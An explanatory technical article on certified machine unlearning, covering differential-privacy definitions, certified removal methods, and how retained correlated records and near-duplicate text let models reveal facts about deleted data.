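# Formal definitions of machine unlearning when training data is correlated

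## What does certified unlearning promise?

Machine unlearning removes chosen records from a machine-learning model that has already trained on them. Certified unlearning also requires a proof that the resulting model is nearly indistinguishable from one that never trained on those records. Real records often carry information about each other (siblings share genes, and both parties to a correspondence keep a copy of it), which makes it less clear what the proof guarantees.

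A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm adjusts until the model fits a collection of examples, called the training data. Each entry in the training data, such as a patient's file or a photograph, is a record. People sometimes want their records removed. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) reproduce an e-mail that one of them received from UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical data on half a million participants. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers were to stop using their data, which had already been used to train thousands of models. The European Union's data protection regulation gives individuals a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete departed users' data and the models derived from it.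 *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) calls this decision potentially landmark.

Removing a record's influence from a trained model is harder than erasing a file from a disk, because training mixes the contributions of all records into the same parameters. The sure way to do it is to discard the model and rerun the training algorithm from scratch on the retained data, meaning whatever remains after the deleted records are removed. The resulting model is the retraining reference, the standard against which the field measures unlearning methods. But training a large model can take weeks and cost millions, the operator has to keep the entire dataset in storage, and deletion requests can arrive at any time. Researchers therefore look for less expensive ways to update the existing model, and they need a definition of when such an update is as good as retraining.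 Most of the vocabulary for that definition came from differential privacy.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a randomised procedure M that takes in a dataset and puts out a release, which can be anything an observer gets to see: a statistic, a model, a model's answers. In the form that Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, gives it, M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record and for every set T of possible releases,

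Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ T].

The bound holds in both directions because x and x′ can be swapped. The probabilities come only from M's randomness, since the two datasets are fixed.

Suppose that in a survey about an embarrassing habit, each respondent gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. People with the habit answer "yes" three times as often as people without it, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who thought a respondent equally likely to have the habit or not should, after hearing "yes", put the odds that they have it at three to one. The other standard method is to compute a statistic exactly and add noise to it. Among 1,000 people, one record can change the fraction with the habit by at most 0.001, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric, sharply peaked curve) of scale 0.01 gives ε = 0.1. The most that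 one record can change a statistic is called its *sensitivity*, and the noise is scaled in proportion to it.

A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, allows a small additive slack:

Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ T] + δ.

One can read δ as a cap on the probability that the ε bound fails badly, and it must be very small for the guarantee to be meaningful. Suppose a procedure holds 10,000 records and, half the time, publishes one at random. Each record is published with probability 1/20,000, so the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00005, even though it exposes someone's record in about half of its runs.

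Two consequences of the definition matter for unlearning. The first, *post-processing*, means that no one can weaken the guarantee by working on a release without going back to the data. If 400 of 1,000 respondents in the survey answer "yes", an analyst can correct for the false answers and estimate that 30% have the habit. The factor of 3 still applies to that estimate for each respondent, whatever correction the analyst uses.

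*Group privacy* concerns changes to several records at once. Vadhan's proof gets from one dataset to the other by changing one record at a time. Each change contributes a factor of e^ε, which gives a factor of e^(kε) for k records. In the survey, the bound for five respondents together is a weak 3⁵ = 243. When δ is nonzero, the additive term also grows, to k·e^(kε)·δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, a group of 20 has a factor of about 7.4 and an additive term of 0.0015. For a group of 73, the additive term exceeds 1, so the guarantee is empty because no probability can exceed 1.

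### From exact deletion to a certificate

Training usually starts from random parameters and reads the data in a random order, so retraining twice on the same data gives two different models. A definition of deletion therefore has to compare distributions over models rather than individual models. Below, S is the training data, U is the set of deleted records, S∖U is the retained data, and A is the training algorithm.

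Ginart and colleagues ask for equality. A deletion operation R receives the data, the trained model and the record z to delete, and for every S and every z its output must have exactly the distribution of a retrained model:

R(S, A(S), z) =_d A(S∖{z}),

where =_d means "equal in distribution". Retraining satisfies this trivially, for any algorithm whatever, which is why they treat deletion as a problem about computing time. In a few cases a shortcut is just as exact. Suppose the "model" is the average of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which is 6, and the request is to delete the 10. Subtracting the deleted value's share and rescaling gives (5/4)·(6 − 10/5) = 5, the average of the other four. Sekhari and colleagues use this kind of update as their example of perfect deletion without retraining.

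Few models can be updated to match the retrained model exactly, so the natural relaxation is to accept an update that comes close. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows why closeness in the parameters is the wrong criterion. It describes a regression in which a particular weight is nonzero only if a particular record is in the training data. Suppose an update shrinks that weight from 3 to 0.001. The model is now very close to the retrained one, whose weight is exactly zero, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that the record was in the training data.

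Their own criterion, *certified removal*, takes over the DP inequality. For every dataset S, every record z in it and every set W of models, a removal mechanism R must satisfy

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[R(S, A(S), z) ∈ W] / Pr[A(S∖{z}) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε,

and there is an (ε, δ) version with the usual slack. To meet it for linear classifiers they add a random term to the loss that training minimises, large enough to drown whatever trace the update leaves behind.

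The version most later work adopts is the (ε, δ)-unlearning of Sekhari and colleagues. It has a separate unlearning algorithm, Ā, which sees the deleted records, the trained model and some stored statistics T(S) about the data, such as an average, though not necessarily the data. For all S, all U ⊆ S of at most m records and all sets W of models,

Pr[Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U)) ∈ W] + δ,

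and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged.

The left side describes the actual history, in which the operator trained on all the data and Ā then processed a request to unlearn U. The right side describes a hypothetical history without U, in which the operator trained only on the retained data and Ā then ran with an empty request, ∅. W can be the set of models that pass any test an observer might apply. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, if 20% of models from the right-hand history would pass a test, at most 22.1% of unlearned models would pass it. An unlearning certificate is a proof that both inequalities hold.

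Because Ā appears on the right-hand side, it can add noise to both sides of the comparison, and training itself can be deterministic. The criteria of Ginart and of Guo instead compare with the output of training alone, so any noise meant to mask the difference must be part of training from the start, even if nobody ever requests a deletion. The drawback of including Ā is that the retraining reference is now, strictly, a retrained model with added noise.

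The inequality holds for every dataset and every deletion set U, however the data were generated, but it assumes that U is chosen independently of the algorithm's random choices. Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, study adaptive requests, which people make in response to published models.

Any DP training algorithm already meets the definition with an Ā that does nothing, because no single record could have changed the model much. For larger deletions, the guarantee relies on group privacy, which reduces accuracy. Sekhari and colleagues measure this effect by *deletion capacity*, the number of records one can delete before the expected error on new data rises more than 0.01 above the best achievable. For a model with d parameters and n training records, and for convex losses (bowl-shaped error surfaces with no false minima), methods that ignore which records are to be deleted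 have a capacity of order n/√d. Their own algorithm, which uses U, reaches n/d^(1/4). At d = 10,000, these capacities are a hundredth and a tenth of the data, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### A certified method, step by step

For years, most certificates required a convex loss, which excludes neural networks. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no assumption about the shape of the loss. It continues training the existing model on the retained data while adding noise.

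It begins with the trained parameter vector w. If the length of w exceeds a bound C₀, the algorithm shrinks it to C₀; this is *clipping*. Whatever vector training without U would have produced, clipping it in the same way puts it within 2C₀ of this one. Next the algorithm draws a batch of retained records and computes the gradient g, the direction in which the model's error on the batch rises fastest. It clips g to length C₁, takes a small step the other way, and adds fresh Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every parameter:

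w_new = w − γ·(clip(g, C₁) + λ·w) + noise.

Here γ is the learning rate, and λ sets the strength of an optional pull towards zero. After T such steps, no more noise is added, and ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data restores the model's accuracy.

The proof compares this with an imaginary run that nobody has to carry out. It starts from the model that training on S∖U alone would have given and then goes through the same noisy steps. At the outset the two runs are at most 2C₀ apart. Without the pull towards zero, each clipped step can widen the gap by no more than 2γC₁, while each dose of noise hides a part of it. By the end the noise has covered the whole gap, to within (ε, δ), if

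σ² = 9·ln(1/δ)·(C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

So the certificate concerns two runs of noisy fine-tuning, one starting from the full model and the other from a model trained without U. Ordinary retraining, without noise, only provides the starting point for the second run, which is imaginary.

With C₀ = C₁ = 1, γ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula's variance per step is smallest at T = 100, where it is about 4.1. The crude alternative, which clips the model once and adds all the noise at once, needs a variance of about 94. The variances over 100 steps sum to more than 400, so the method adds more noise in total. Its advantage must come from the gradient steps between noise additions, which can repair damage as it occurs, and from the pull towards zero, which makes old noise fade.

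In practice the gain over retraining is moderate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Koloskova and colleagues made a network with 20,000 parameters unlearn a random tenth of its training data, at the ε and δ just given. To get back to 40% accuracy, noisy fine-tuning took 10 passes through the data, the one-dose method 12, and retraining 18. Reaching 50% took 23, 25 and 30 passes respectively. In the run they plot, accuracy falls almost to zero during the noisy phase, then recovers enough within about one pass to overtake retraining. The network is tiny by current standards, and they acknowledge that the noise becomes a bigger problem as the number of parameters grows.

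They also tried the DP route on the harder CIFAR-100, training only the last layers of a network pretrained on public images. DP training with a group-privacy guarantee never got above 20% accuracy in 50 passes, even when the guarantee was very weak (ε = 50). Noisy fine-tuning reached 60% in 32 passes at ε = 1, though plain retraining needed only 34.

The more common method adds the noise at a different point. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) works with Sekhari's definition and takes a single Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss to estimate where retraining would have ended up. It then adds Gaussian noise once, in proportion to the largest possible distance between the estimate and the retrained model. It needs strong convexity to bound that distance.

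### What the certificate leaves in view

Certified unlearning borrows its measure of closeness from differential privacy (DP), which requires two output distributions to match up to a factor of e^ε and a slack of δ. DP protects every record because it compares each dataset with all of its neighbours, whereas an unlearning certificate compares two histories that share the same retained data, and so does not protect every record. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) describes the aim as "to hide what has been removed, but not what remains".

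Certified unlearning can need less noise than differential privacy (DP), as the median of a set of ages between 0 and 100 shows. Adding a 100 to the ages 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100 moves the median from 0 to 50, and a DP release must carry enough noise to hide a change that large, whatever the actual ages are. If the retained ages are 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42, one extra record can shift the median by at most half a year, so noise a hundred times smaller is enough to hide whether there was a deleted record. The noise level then reveals that the retained ages are close together. DP forbids this because the noise level could reveal which of two neighbouring datasets was used. It is harmless for unlearning, since the histories with and without the deleted record have the same retained data and therefore the same noise.

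Noisy fine-tuning also relies on being allowed to use the retained records without protecting their privacy. Its last phase uses them repeatedly with no noise, which post-processing in the DP sense would not permit. Koloskova and colleagues can allow this because they treat the deleted records as private and the retained ones as public. A nearest-neighbour classifier is a clearer example of unlearning without differential privacy. It stores its training records and gives each new case the label of the closest one, so removing a record deletes it perfectly, with ε = 0, as Guo and colleagues point out, but the classifier is not differentially private at all. Ginart and colleagues give the extreme example of an operation that prints the entire dataset in the clear, which can still support deletion provided the deleted record is missing from the printout.

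Certified unlearning removes a record's effect on the model. To establish this, one holds the retained data fixed and asks whether the output would have been different without the record. Certified unlearning does not necessarily remove information about the record, meaning what an observer can infer about its contents from the release. That information depends on how the deleted record is related to the retained ones, and no term in Sekhari's inequality describes that relation.

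The distinction predates unlearning. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, illustrate it with a smoker whose insurer reads a study showing that smoking causes cancer. The insurer learns something about him that it would have learned whether or not he took part in the study. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, observe that the two notions are nearly equivalent when the deleted and retained records share little information, and that treating retraining as a privacy goal implicitly assumes this.

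## Does the certificate protect a fact that the retained records imply?

The certificate does not protect a fact about the deleted record that the retained records imply. A model retrained on those records can reveal the fact, and an unlearned model that meets the certificate must then reveal almost as much.

The *secret* is the statement about the deleted record that an observer should not be able to infer, such as that a patient carried a certain gene. The observer starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over whole datasets that includes any correlations between records that the observer knows about. Seeing a release then shifts the observer's odds that the secret is true, and the release's *leakage* is the logarithm of the largest factor by which it can shift those odds.

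### A bound in both directions

Take δ = 0 first. Let O be the unlearned model and O* the retraining reference, including any noise that the unlearning algorithm adds when it processes an empty request. For every dataset S with retained data R, and every set W of models, the certificate gives

e^(−ε) · Pr[O* ∈ W | R] ≤ Pr[O ∈ W | S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O* ∈ W | R].

The observer does not know S. To find how probable W is when the secret s is true, one averages these inequalities over all the datasets in which it is true, weighting each dataset as the prior does. The factors e^(−ε) and e^ε are the same for every dataset, so they survive the averaging:

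e^(−ε) · Pr[O* ∈ W | s true] ≤ Pr[O ∈ W | s true] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O* ∈ W | s true].

The same holds for the datasets in which s is false. Now let Λ(W) be the probability that O lands in W when s is true, divided by the probability when s is false, and let Λ*(W) be the same ratio for O*. By Bayes' rule, Λ is the factor by which the observer's odds change on learning that the model lies in W. Dividing one pair of inequalities by the other gives

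e^(−2ε) · Λ*(W) ≤ Λ(W) ≤ e^(2ε) · Λ*(W).

The retraining reference does not use the deleted record, so Λ* can differ from 1 only if the retained records are distributed differently when the secret is true. The upper bound limits how much unlearning can add to what those records already reveal, and the lower bound limits how much it can remove. Each limit is a factor of e^(2ε), so on a log scale the leakage of the unlearned model is within 2ε of the retraining reference's, whatever the prior.

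The exponent is 2ε because the unlearned model can deviate from the reference in opposite directions for the two values of the secret. Suppose the retained records are unrelated to the secret, and the reference shows some visible quirk 38% of the time. At ε = 0.5, a certified model could show the quirk 62% of the time when the secret is true and 23% of the time when it is false. Each figure is within a factor of e^0.5 of 38%, but the two differ by a factor of e. An observer who starts at even odds and sees the quirk would then put the probability that the secret is true at 73%.

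The derivation given here is original. The closest published result is a lemma in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) about two different deletion sets that leave the same retained data. Both unlearned models are within ε of one shared reference, so they are within 2ε of each other. That covers the case Λ* = 1, where the retained data do not vary with the secret. For differential privacy (DP), *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) allows arbitrary priors. It compares what an observer believes after the real release with what the same observer would believe if a default value had replaced one person's record, and proves that the two beliefs about any dataset are within a factor of e^(2ε). The comparison had to be between two posteriors because no informative release can limit how far an observer moves from the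 prior for all priors at once. The unlearning bound makes the same kind of comparison, with retraining as the counterfactual.

### Three relatives and a duplicate

Suppose the deleted record states whether a person has a trait that half the population has. Three of that person's relatives remain in the training data, and each matches the deleted person on this trait with probability 0.9, independently of the others given the deleted person's value. A model retrained without the deleted record reveals that all three relatives have the trait.

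If the deleted person had the trait, the chance of three positives was 0.9³ = 0.729. If not, it was 0.1³ = 0.001. The odds shift by a factor of 9³ = 729, which raises the observer's belief that the person had the trait from 50% to 99.9%. A certificate with ε = 0.5 guarantees that the unlearned model shifts the odds by at least 729/e, or about 268, so the belief still rises to at least 99.6%.

All three relatives agree with one another 73% of the time, so this family is not unusual. An observer who sees them agree will almost always be right about the deleted person. When they split two to one, the factor is 9 and the observer's belief is 90%.

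A stricter certificate makes matters worse for the deleted person, since it ties the unlearned model more closely to a reference that gives the trait away:

| ε of the certificate | Smallest possible shift in the odds | Lowest possible belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 93.0% |
| 1 | 99 | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 268 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 597 | 99.8% |
| 0 (exact unlearning) | 729 | 99.9% |

The certificate would permit a model that leaves the observer at even odds only if ε were at least about 3.3. At that value, it would also allow traces of the deleted record itself to shift the odds by a factor of 729, independently of the relatives' records.

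These results depend on how much the retrained model reveals about the relatives. If an observer can extract each relative's trait with only 80% accuracy, each positive answer has probability 0.74 when the deleted person had the trait and 0.26 when not. Three positive answers then multiply the odds that the person had the trait by about 23, which raises the observer's belief to 96%, and the certificate at ε = 0.5 guarantees a belief of at least 89%. If the retrained model reveals nothing about anyone's relatives, Λ* = 1 and the certificate does protect the secret, to within a factor of e^(2ε), but the certificate does not require the retrained model to meet this condition.

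An exact duplicate is the limiting case. Suppose the training data contains two copies of a record and the operator deletes one. A nearest-neighbour classifier can unlearn the deleted copy perfectly, with ε = 0, but anyone who queries it about that person still gets the remaining copy's label. Λ* is infinite because the reference outputs a positive label with probability 1 if the secret is true and 0 if it is false. With δ = 0, every certified model must output a positive label with the same probabilities, however large ε is, so the observer learns the secret with certainty.

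### What a nonzero δ changes

The averaging works as before when δ is above zero, except that each inequality gains an additive δ. If the retraining reference lands in W with probability q₁ when the secret is true and q₀ when it is false, the lower bound becomes

Λ(W) ≥ e^(−ε) · (q₁ − δ) / (e^ε · q₀ + δ).

For the three relatives, q₁ is 0.729 and q₀ is 0.001. With δ = 0.00001, the guaranteed shift falls from 268 to 267. Even with δ = 0.001, which is far too large for most purposes, it is still 167. For the exact duplicate, the smaller δ gives odds of about 100,000 to one instead of certainty. A δ small enough to give the deleted person real protection is too small to weaken the lower bound much.

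The upper bound weakens more, because an unlearning algorithm could, with probability δ, attach the deleted record to the model it releases. An observer who received such a release would learn the secret even if the retained records were unrelated to it, so no bound on Λ can hold for every release. A lemma by Kasiviswanathan and Smith recovers most of the upper bound. Applied to the secret and the released model, it shows that the observer's beliefs after unlearning are close to the beliefs after retraining for all but a small fraction of releases. Close here means within a factor of e^(3ε) plus a slack that one can choose. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001 and a slack of 0.01, the exceptions have a total probability of about 0.2%.

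The slack weakens the guarantee about odds. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) reports the same contrast for differential privacy. When δ is zero, known results bound the observer's belief in terms of the counterfactual belief. For the (ε, δ) version, the result it cites bounds only the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Beliefs of 99.9% and 99.99% differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point in total variation distance, but their odds differ about tenfold.

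### The assumption of no known dependencies

Unlearning research mostly avoids the problem by assuming that the retained records carry no usable information about the deleted ones. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, are unusual in stating this assumption openly. They call it "no known dependencies between forgotten and retained data" and write that it "pervades (often implicitly)" the literature. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' observation about retraining as a privacy goal.

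Their own method, EUPG, shows where the assumption matters. Before any training, the operator makes a protected copy of the data. One version of the method adds differentially private noise to every attribute. The other uses *probabilistic k-anonymity*, which groups similar records into clusters of at least k and shuffles attribute values within each cluster, so that an intruder can link a person to the right record with probability at most 1/k. The operator trains a base model on the protected copy and then fine-tunes it on the original data, which restores accuracy but removes the protection. When a deletion request arrives, the operator discards the fine-tuned model and fine-tunes the base model again, using only the retained original records. The deleted record can then affect the new model only through its protected copy.

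This works fairly well in practice. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues deleted a random 5% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18. After five passes of fine-tuning, EUPG reached 85.4% accuracy with k = 30 and 83.2% with DP at ε = 1. Noisy fine-tuning, which Koloskova and colleagues had tested on a much smaller network, reached 45.9% after the same number of passes, and full retraining reached 94.3%. On average across their neural networks, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues found EUPG almost 15 times faster than retraining.

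The two privacy propositions, one for each kind of protection, both assume no known dependencies between records. Their proofs start from the base model, which inherits the protection of its training data by post-processing. Fine-tuning on the retained originals then brings in unprotected data, so post-processing alone does not cover this step. The proofs rely here on the assumption, which implies that the retained originals add no information about the deleted records. The three relatives' records do add information. At ε = 1, the protected copy of the deleted record can shift the odds by a factor of at most e in either direction. The relatives' original records contribute a factor of 729 regardless, so if the model reveals them, the observer's belief is again at least 99.6%.

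Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues make the model manager responsible for ensuring that no dependencies remain, and they equate this with forgetting all of the requesting individual's data, which is a different task. A manager can reasonably be expected to find a second file on the same patient. But the relatives' records belong to other people who have not asked for deletion, and removing every dependency would mean deleting those records too, or at least knowing how strongly each retained record bears on the deleted one. As a fallback, the threat model assumes that the adversary does not know of any dependencies to exploit. That may be plausible for an obscure statistical regularity in a large table, but hardly for heredity. In the two-sided bound, this assumption sets Λ* to 1.

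Some work treats correlation between deleted and retained records as a threat to accuracy. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) starts from the observation that forgetting a set of samples tends to damage a model's performance on similar retained samples. Its method first forgets the target set while preserving accuracy on the less related samples, then repairs performance on the strongly correlated ones. This second stage is counterproductive if the goal is to prevent inference about the deleted records, since the strongly correlated samples are the most likely to reveal them.

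Empirical tests of unlearning have the same limitation. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues measured forgetting with membership inference, an attack that tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. After unlearning, the attack did about as well as random guessing. This is good evidence that the record's own trace is gone, but the attack could not have detected a leak through the relatives' answers, because those do not depend on whether the record was ever in the training data.

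The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues shows this more clearly, because it estimates ε itself. The auditor keeps the retained data fixed, adds a random half of some candidate batches to the training set, trains the model, unlearns those batches, and tries to guess from the result which batches were added. Guessing better than chance yields a lower bound on the true ε. For noisy fine-tuning, run as its certificate prescribes, the bound was about zero at every setting. For a method whose certificate assumes a convex loss, applied to a neural network that violates the assumption, it was 142.5. The audit can therefore expose a false certificate. But the retained data are the same in every run, so nothing they imply about the deleted records can help the auditor guess, and a model that reveals the relatives perfectly could still pass.

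### Retain sensitivity

The certificate's indifference to the retained records is what lets it make do with less noise than DP. Heinzler and colleagues measure the possible saving with a quantity they call *retain sensitivity*. For a function f of the data, such as a median or a vector of trained parameters, and for deletions of at most m records, it is

RS(R) = max ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖,

where the maximum runs over all sets Z of at most m records that could have been added to R. It is never larger than the global sensitivity, the largest change between any two datasets that differ in m records, which DP noise usually has to cover.

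They prove that Gaussian noise with standard deviation

σ = RS(R) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

is enough for an (ε, δ) certificate when ε is below 1. Both histories share R and therefore σ, so the noise only has to hide a shift no larger than RS(R). If the unlearning algorithm first updates the model towards the retrained one, RS measures the error that remains after the update instead.

How much this reduces the noise depends on the data. For the total weight of a minimum spanning tree (the lowest-weight set of links that connects every point in a network), the ratio of retain to global sensitivity was close to one in a Bitcoin network. It was orders of magnitude smaller in a network of migration within Austria, where a few enormous links determine the worst case. For models that minimise an average loss, the reduction depends on the curvature of the loss, because an extra record moves the minimum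 less when the curvature is higher. A worst-case analysis can rely only on the curvature λ that comes from a penalty on large parameters. The retained data usually add curvature, for a total of λ_R, and the bound on the noise is multiplied by λ/λ_R. On Californian census data, with a least-squares loss and the smallest penalty tested, the formula gives a reduction of about 480 times. For the Newton-step method of Sekhari and colleagues, the ratio is cubed, so ten times the curvature means a thousandth of the noise. In tests on handwritten digits with small penalties, classifiers were close to random guessing with worst-case noise, but could come near the accuracy of retraining with noise scaled to retain sensitivity.

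The noise that this removes also obscured the retained records, because noise in a released model obscures everything the model reveals, including whatever the relatives' records imply about the deleted person. This protection was unintended, and no certificate guaranteed it. In the two-sided bound, the noise is part of the retraining reference O*, so reducing it raises Λ* and leaves ε unchanged.

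The size of the effect can be startling. Suppose a clinic publishes the median of a blood measurement, on a scale from 0 to 100, for five members of a family after deleting the record of a sixth. If the sixth carried a certain gene, the five values are 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62; if not, they are 38 to 42. An observer who knows this begins at even odds. The clinic wants a certificate with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. As with the median of ages earlier, the global sensitivity is 50 and the retain sensitivity 0.5. Covering the first takes noise with a standard deviation of about 484, and a published value of 60 then moves the observer's belief from 50% to 50.02%. Covering the second takes noise of only about 4.8. The same published value now shifts the odds by a factor of about 5,000, and the belief rises to 99.98%. The certificate is identical in the two cases. (The release with the larger noise is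 also useless to everybody else, which is why the saving is attractive.)

When records are correlated, it can be harmful for the noise level σ to reveal how spread out the retained records are. If carriers' families had closely spaced values and other families had widely spaced ones, an observer who learned σ could infer carrier status without seeing the median.

Heinzler and colleagues ask for definitions to specify whether unlearning is meant only to match retraining or also to protect deleted and retained records from attacks that compare successive models. Their analysis also shows that a model with DP-scale noise satisfies a stronger unlearning certificate than its DP parameter suggests, with ε smaller by the ratio of retain to global sensitivity. That ratio is 1 to 100 in the clinic's case, so keeping the larger noise would lower the certificate's ε from 0.5 to 0.005. The larger noise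 would also protect each retained record, but it would make the median unusable.

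## Do trained models give back deleted facts through retained ones?

Trained models sometimes reveal deleted text and facts through what they retain, even after retraining from scratch. In some experiments, researchers train a model without the target, so they measure what the retraining reference reveals. A leak there counts against retraining as the standard, because even a method certified to match retraining exactly would leave the leak in place. In other experiments, they apply an approximate unlearning method, usually one without a certificate, to a model that has learned the target. A leak there may only mean that the method fell short of retraining.

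### Retraining without the text

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the standard in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained language models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web pages. They then took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them, and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. They deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the check. The new model still completed about 40% of them word for word.

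The new model is the retraining reference for this deletion. If retrained models complete 40% of the deleted sequences on average, exactly unlearned models would too, and a model certified at ε = 0.5 must still complete at least 40%/e^0.5, or about 24%, of them on average.

The surviving sequences have near-copies elsewhere in the training data. Liu and colleagues searched for near-copies of a random sample of these sequences and found some for every sequence in the sample. Many of the sequences come from web templates. A genealogy site, for example, uses much the same page for each surname, so after one page is deleted, the model can still learn the template from the others and take the surname from the prompt.

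Liu and colleagues also tested a stricter deletion rule, which removed every passage that shared any five consecutive tokens with a target. The new model completed only about 1% of the sequences, but the rule discarded about 31% of the training data, compared with 0.05% for exact deletion. The remaining completions were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model producing a distinctive passage with nothing like it in the training data.

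The 40% applies to sequences that the first model had memorised, and models memorise repeated text more readily, so it is not the chance that a deleted private letter will reappear. For a private record, the risk depends on whether near-copies remain in the retained data, such as a reply that quotes a deleted e-mail.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, replicated the result on a larger scale, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences, although none of them appeared verbatim in its training data. This figure is higher than the earlier study's, but the two studies used different data and models, so the difference does not establish that more training data makes the problem worse. More text does offer more chances of a near-copy.

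Even badly corrupted near-copies can be enough for a model to reproduce a text. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues chose recent texts of about 1,000 characters that their models could not have seen, and made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. In one variant, they replaced about half of the tokens in each version at random. After fine-tuning (further training) on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original verbatim. Larger models generally did better across the different kinds of corruption. Making the corrupted versions requires having the whole text beforehand, so the experiment gives little indication of how often this happens by accident. But it does show that a deleted text can remain recoverable even when a search of the retained data finds no copies of it.

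Liu and colleagues conclude that unlearning alone may not prevent a model from producing a given text.

### Facts that no record states

In the example of the three relatives, the observer had to extract each relative's trait and then work out what the traits implied. A model can also make that inference itself during training. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". The place was Paris, but the statements did not include that fact. They used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances, so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

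The researchers trained ten models, each on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. The models could also use this inference to answer other questions. When asked to pick a typical food of the hidden place from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, they gave the right food a probability of 57%.

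This experiment's result bears on the retraining reference even though nothing was deleted, because the training data resemble what would remain after deleting the one record that named the city. Distances to three known cities are normally enough to fix a point on the globe, so the data almost completely determined which city it was, but the models identified it only about half the time. A trained model can therefore reveal much less than its training data imply, and how much less depends on the model.

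The inference seems to have happened during training. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the task when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the same statements in its prompt and did not let it reason step by step. After a deletion, an observer who asks one direct question may therefore get the secret without knowing which retained records imply it, or that any do.

Results on their other four tasks varied. Models trained only on the results of single coin flips gave some indication of the coin's bias. The researchers trained 24 GPT-3.5 models, each on a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. The probabilities these models assigned to 80% were enough to classify 22 of them correctly. Telling the two biases apart with 90% confidence requires at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined many records. Models did poorly, though better than the baseline, when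 they had to identify two unnamed functions from the functions' outputs. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time probably couldn't infer hidden facts in situations that matter for safety, because the inferences would be much more complex. They had also built each dataset around the hidden fact, whereas evidence in ordinary training data is scattered among irrelevant documents. Both models they tested are now old, and GPT-4 did better than the other, which is a reason not to assume that newer models have the same limits.

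### Deep unlearning

Most unlearning methods for language models try to stop the model from stating a particular fact, rather than trying to match a retrained model. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) asked whether someone could still deduce the fact from other facts the model states.

They represent what a model knows as a set K of facts, each linking two things by a relation, and add a set ℛ of logical rules. The *deductive closure* Ω(K, ℛ) contains every fact in K and everything that follows from them by repeated use of the rules. If a method removes a set U of facts in order to forget a target k, it achieves *deep unlearning* when

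k ∉ Ω(K∖U, ℛ).

Their example is a fictitious family. The fact to delete is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. The model has also learned that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and that he is Wyatt's father. One of the rules is that a woman is the parent of any child whose father is her husband. A method that removes only the target fact fails, because the other two facts and this rule imply it. The method must also remove at least one of those two facts.

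There are thus two *minimal deep unlearning sets*. A set is minimal if dropping any fact from it would make the target deducible again. *Recall* is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using the minimal set for which this share is highest. *Accuracy* is the share of the facts outside that set that the model retains. Suppose the model starts with these three facts and seven unrelated ones. Removing only the target gives a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1. Removing all three family facts gives a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 7/8, since one of the eight facts that could have stayed is gone. Removing the target and the marriage gives 1 for both.

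Any set of removals that blocks every deduction of the target must contain a minimal set, so a recall below 1 means that someone who knows the rules can still deduce the target. A recall of 0.8 measures only progress toward removing a minimal set.

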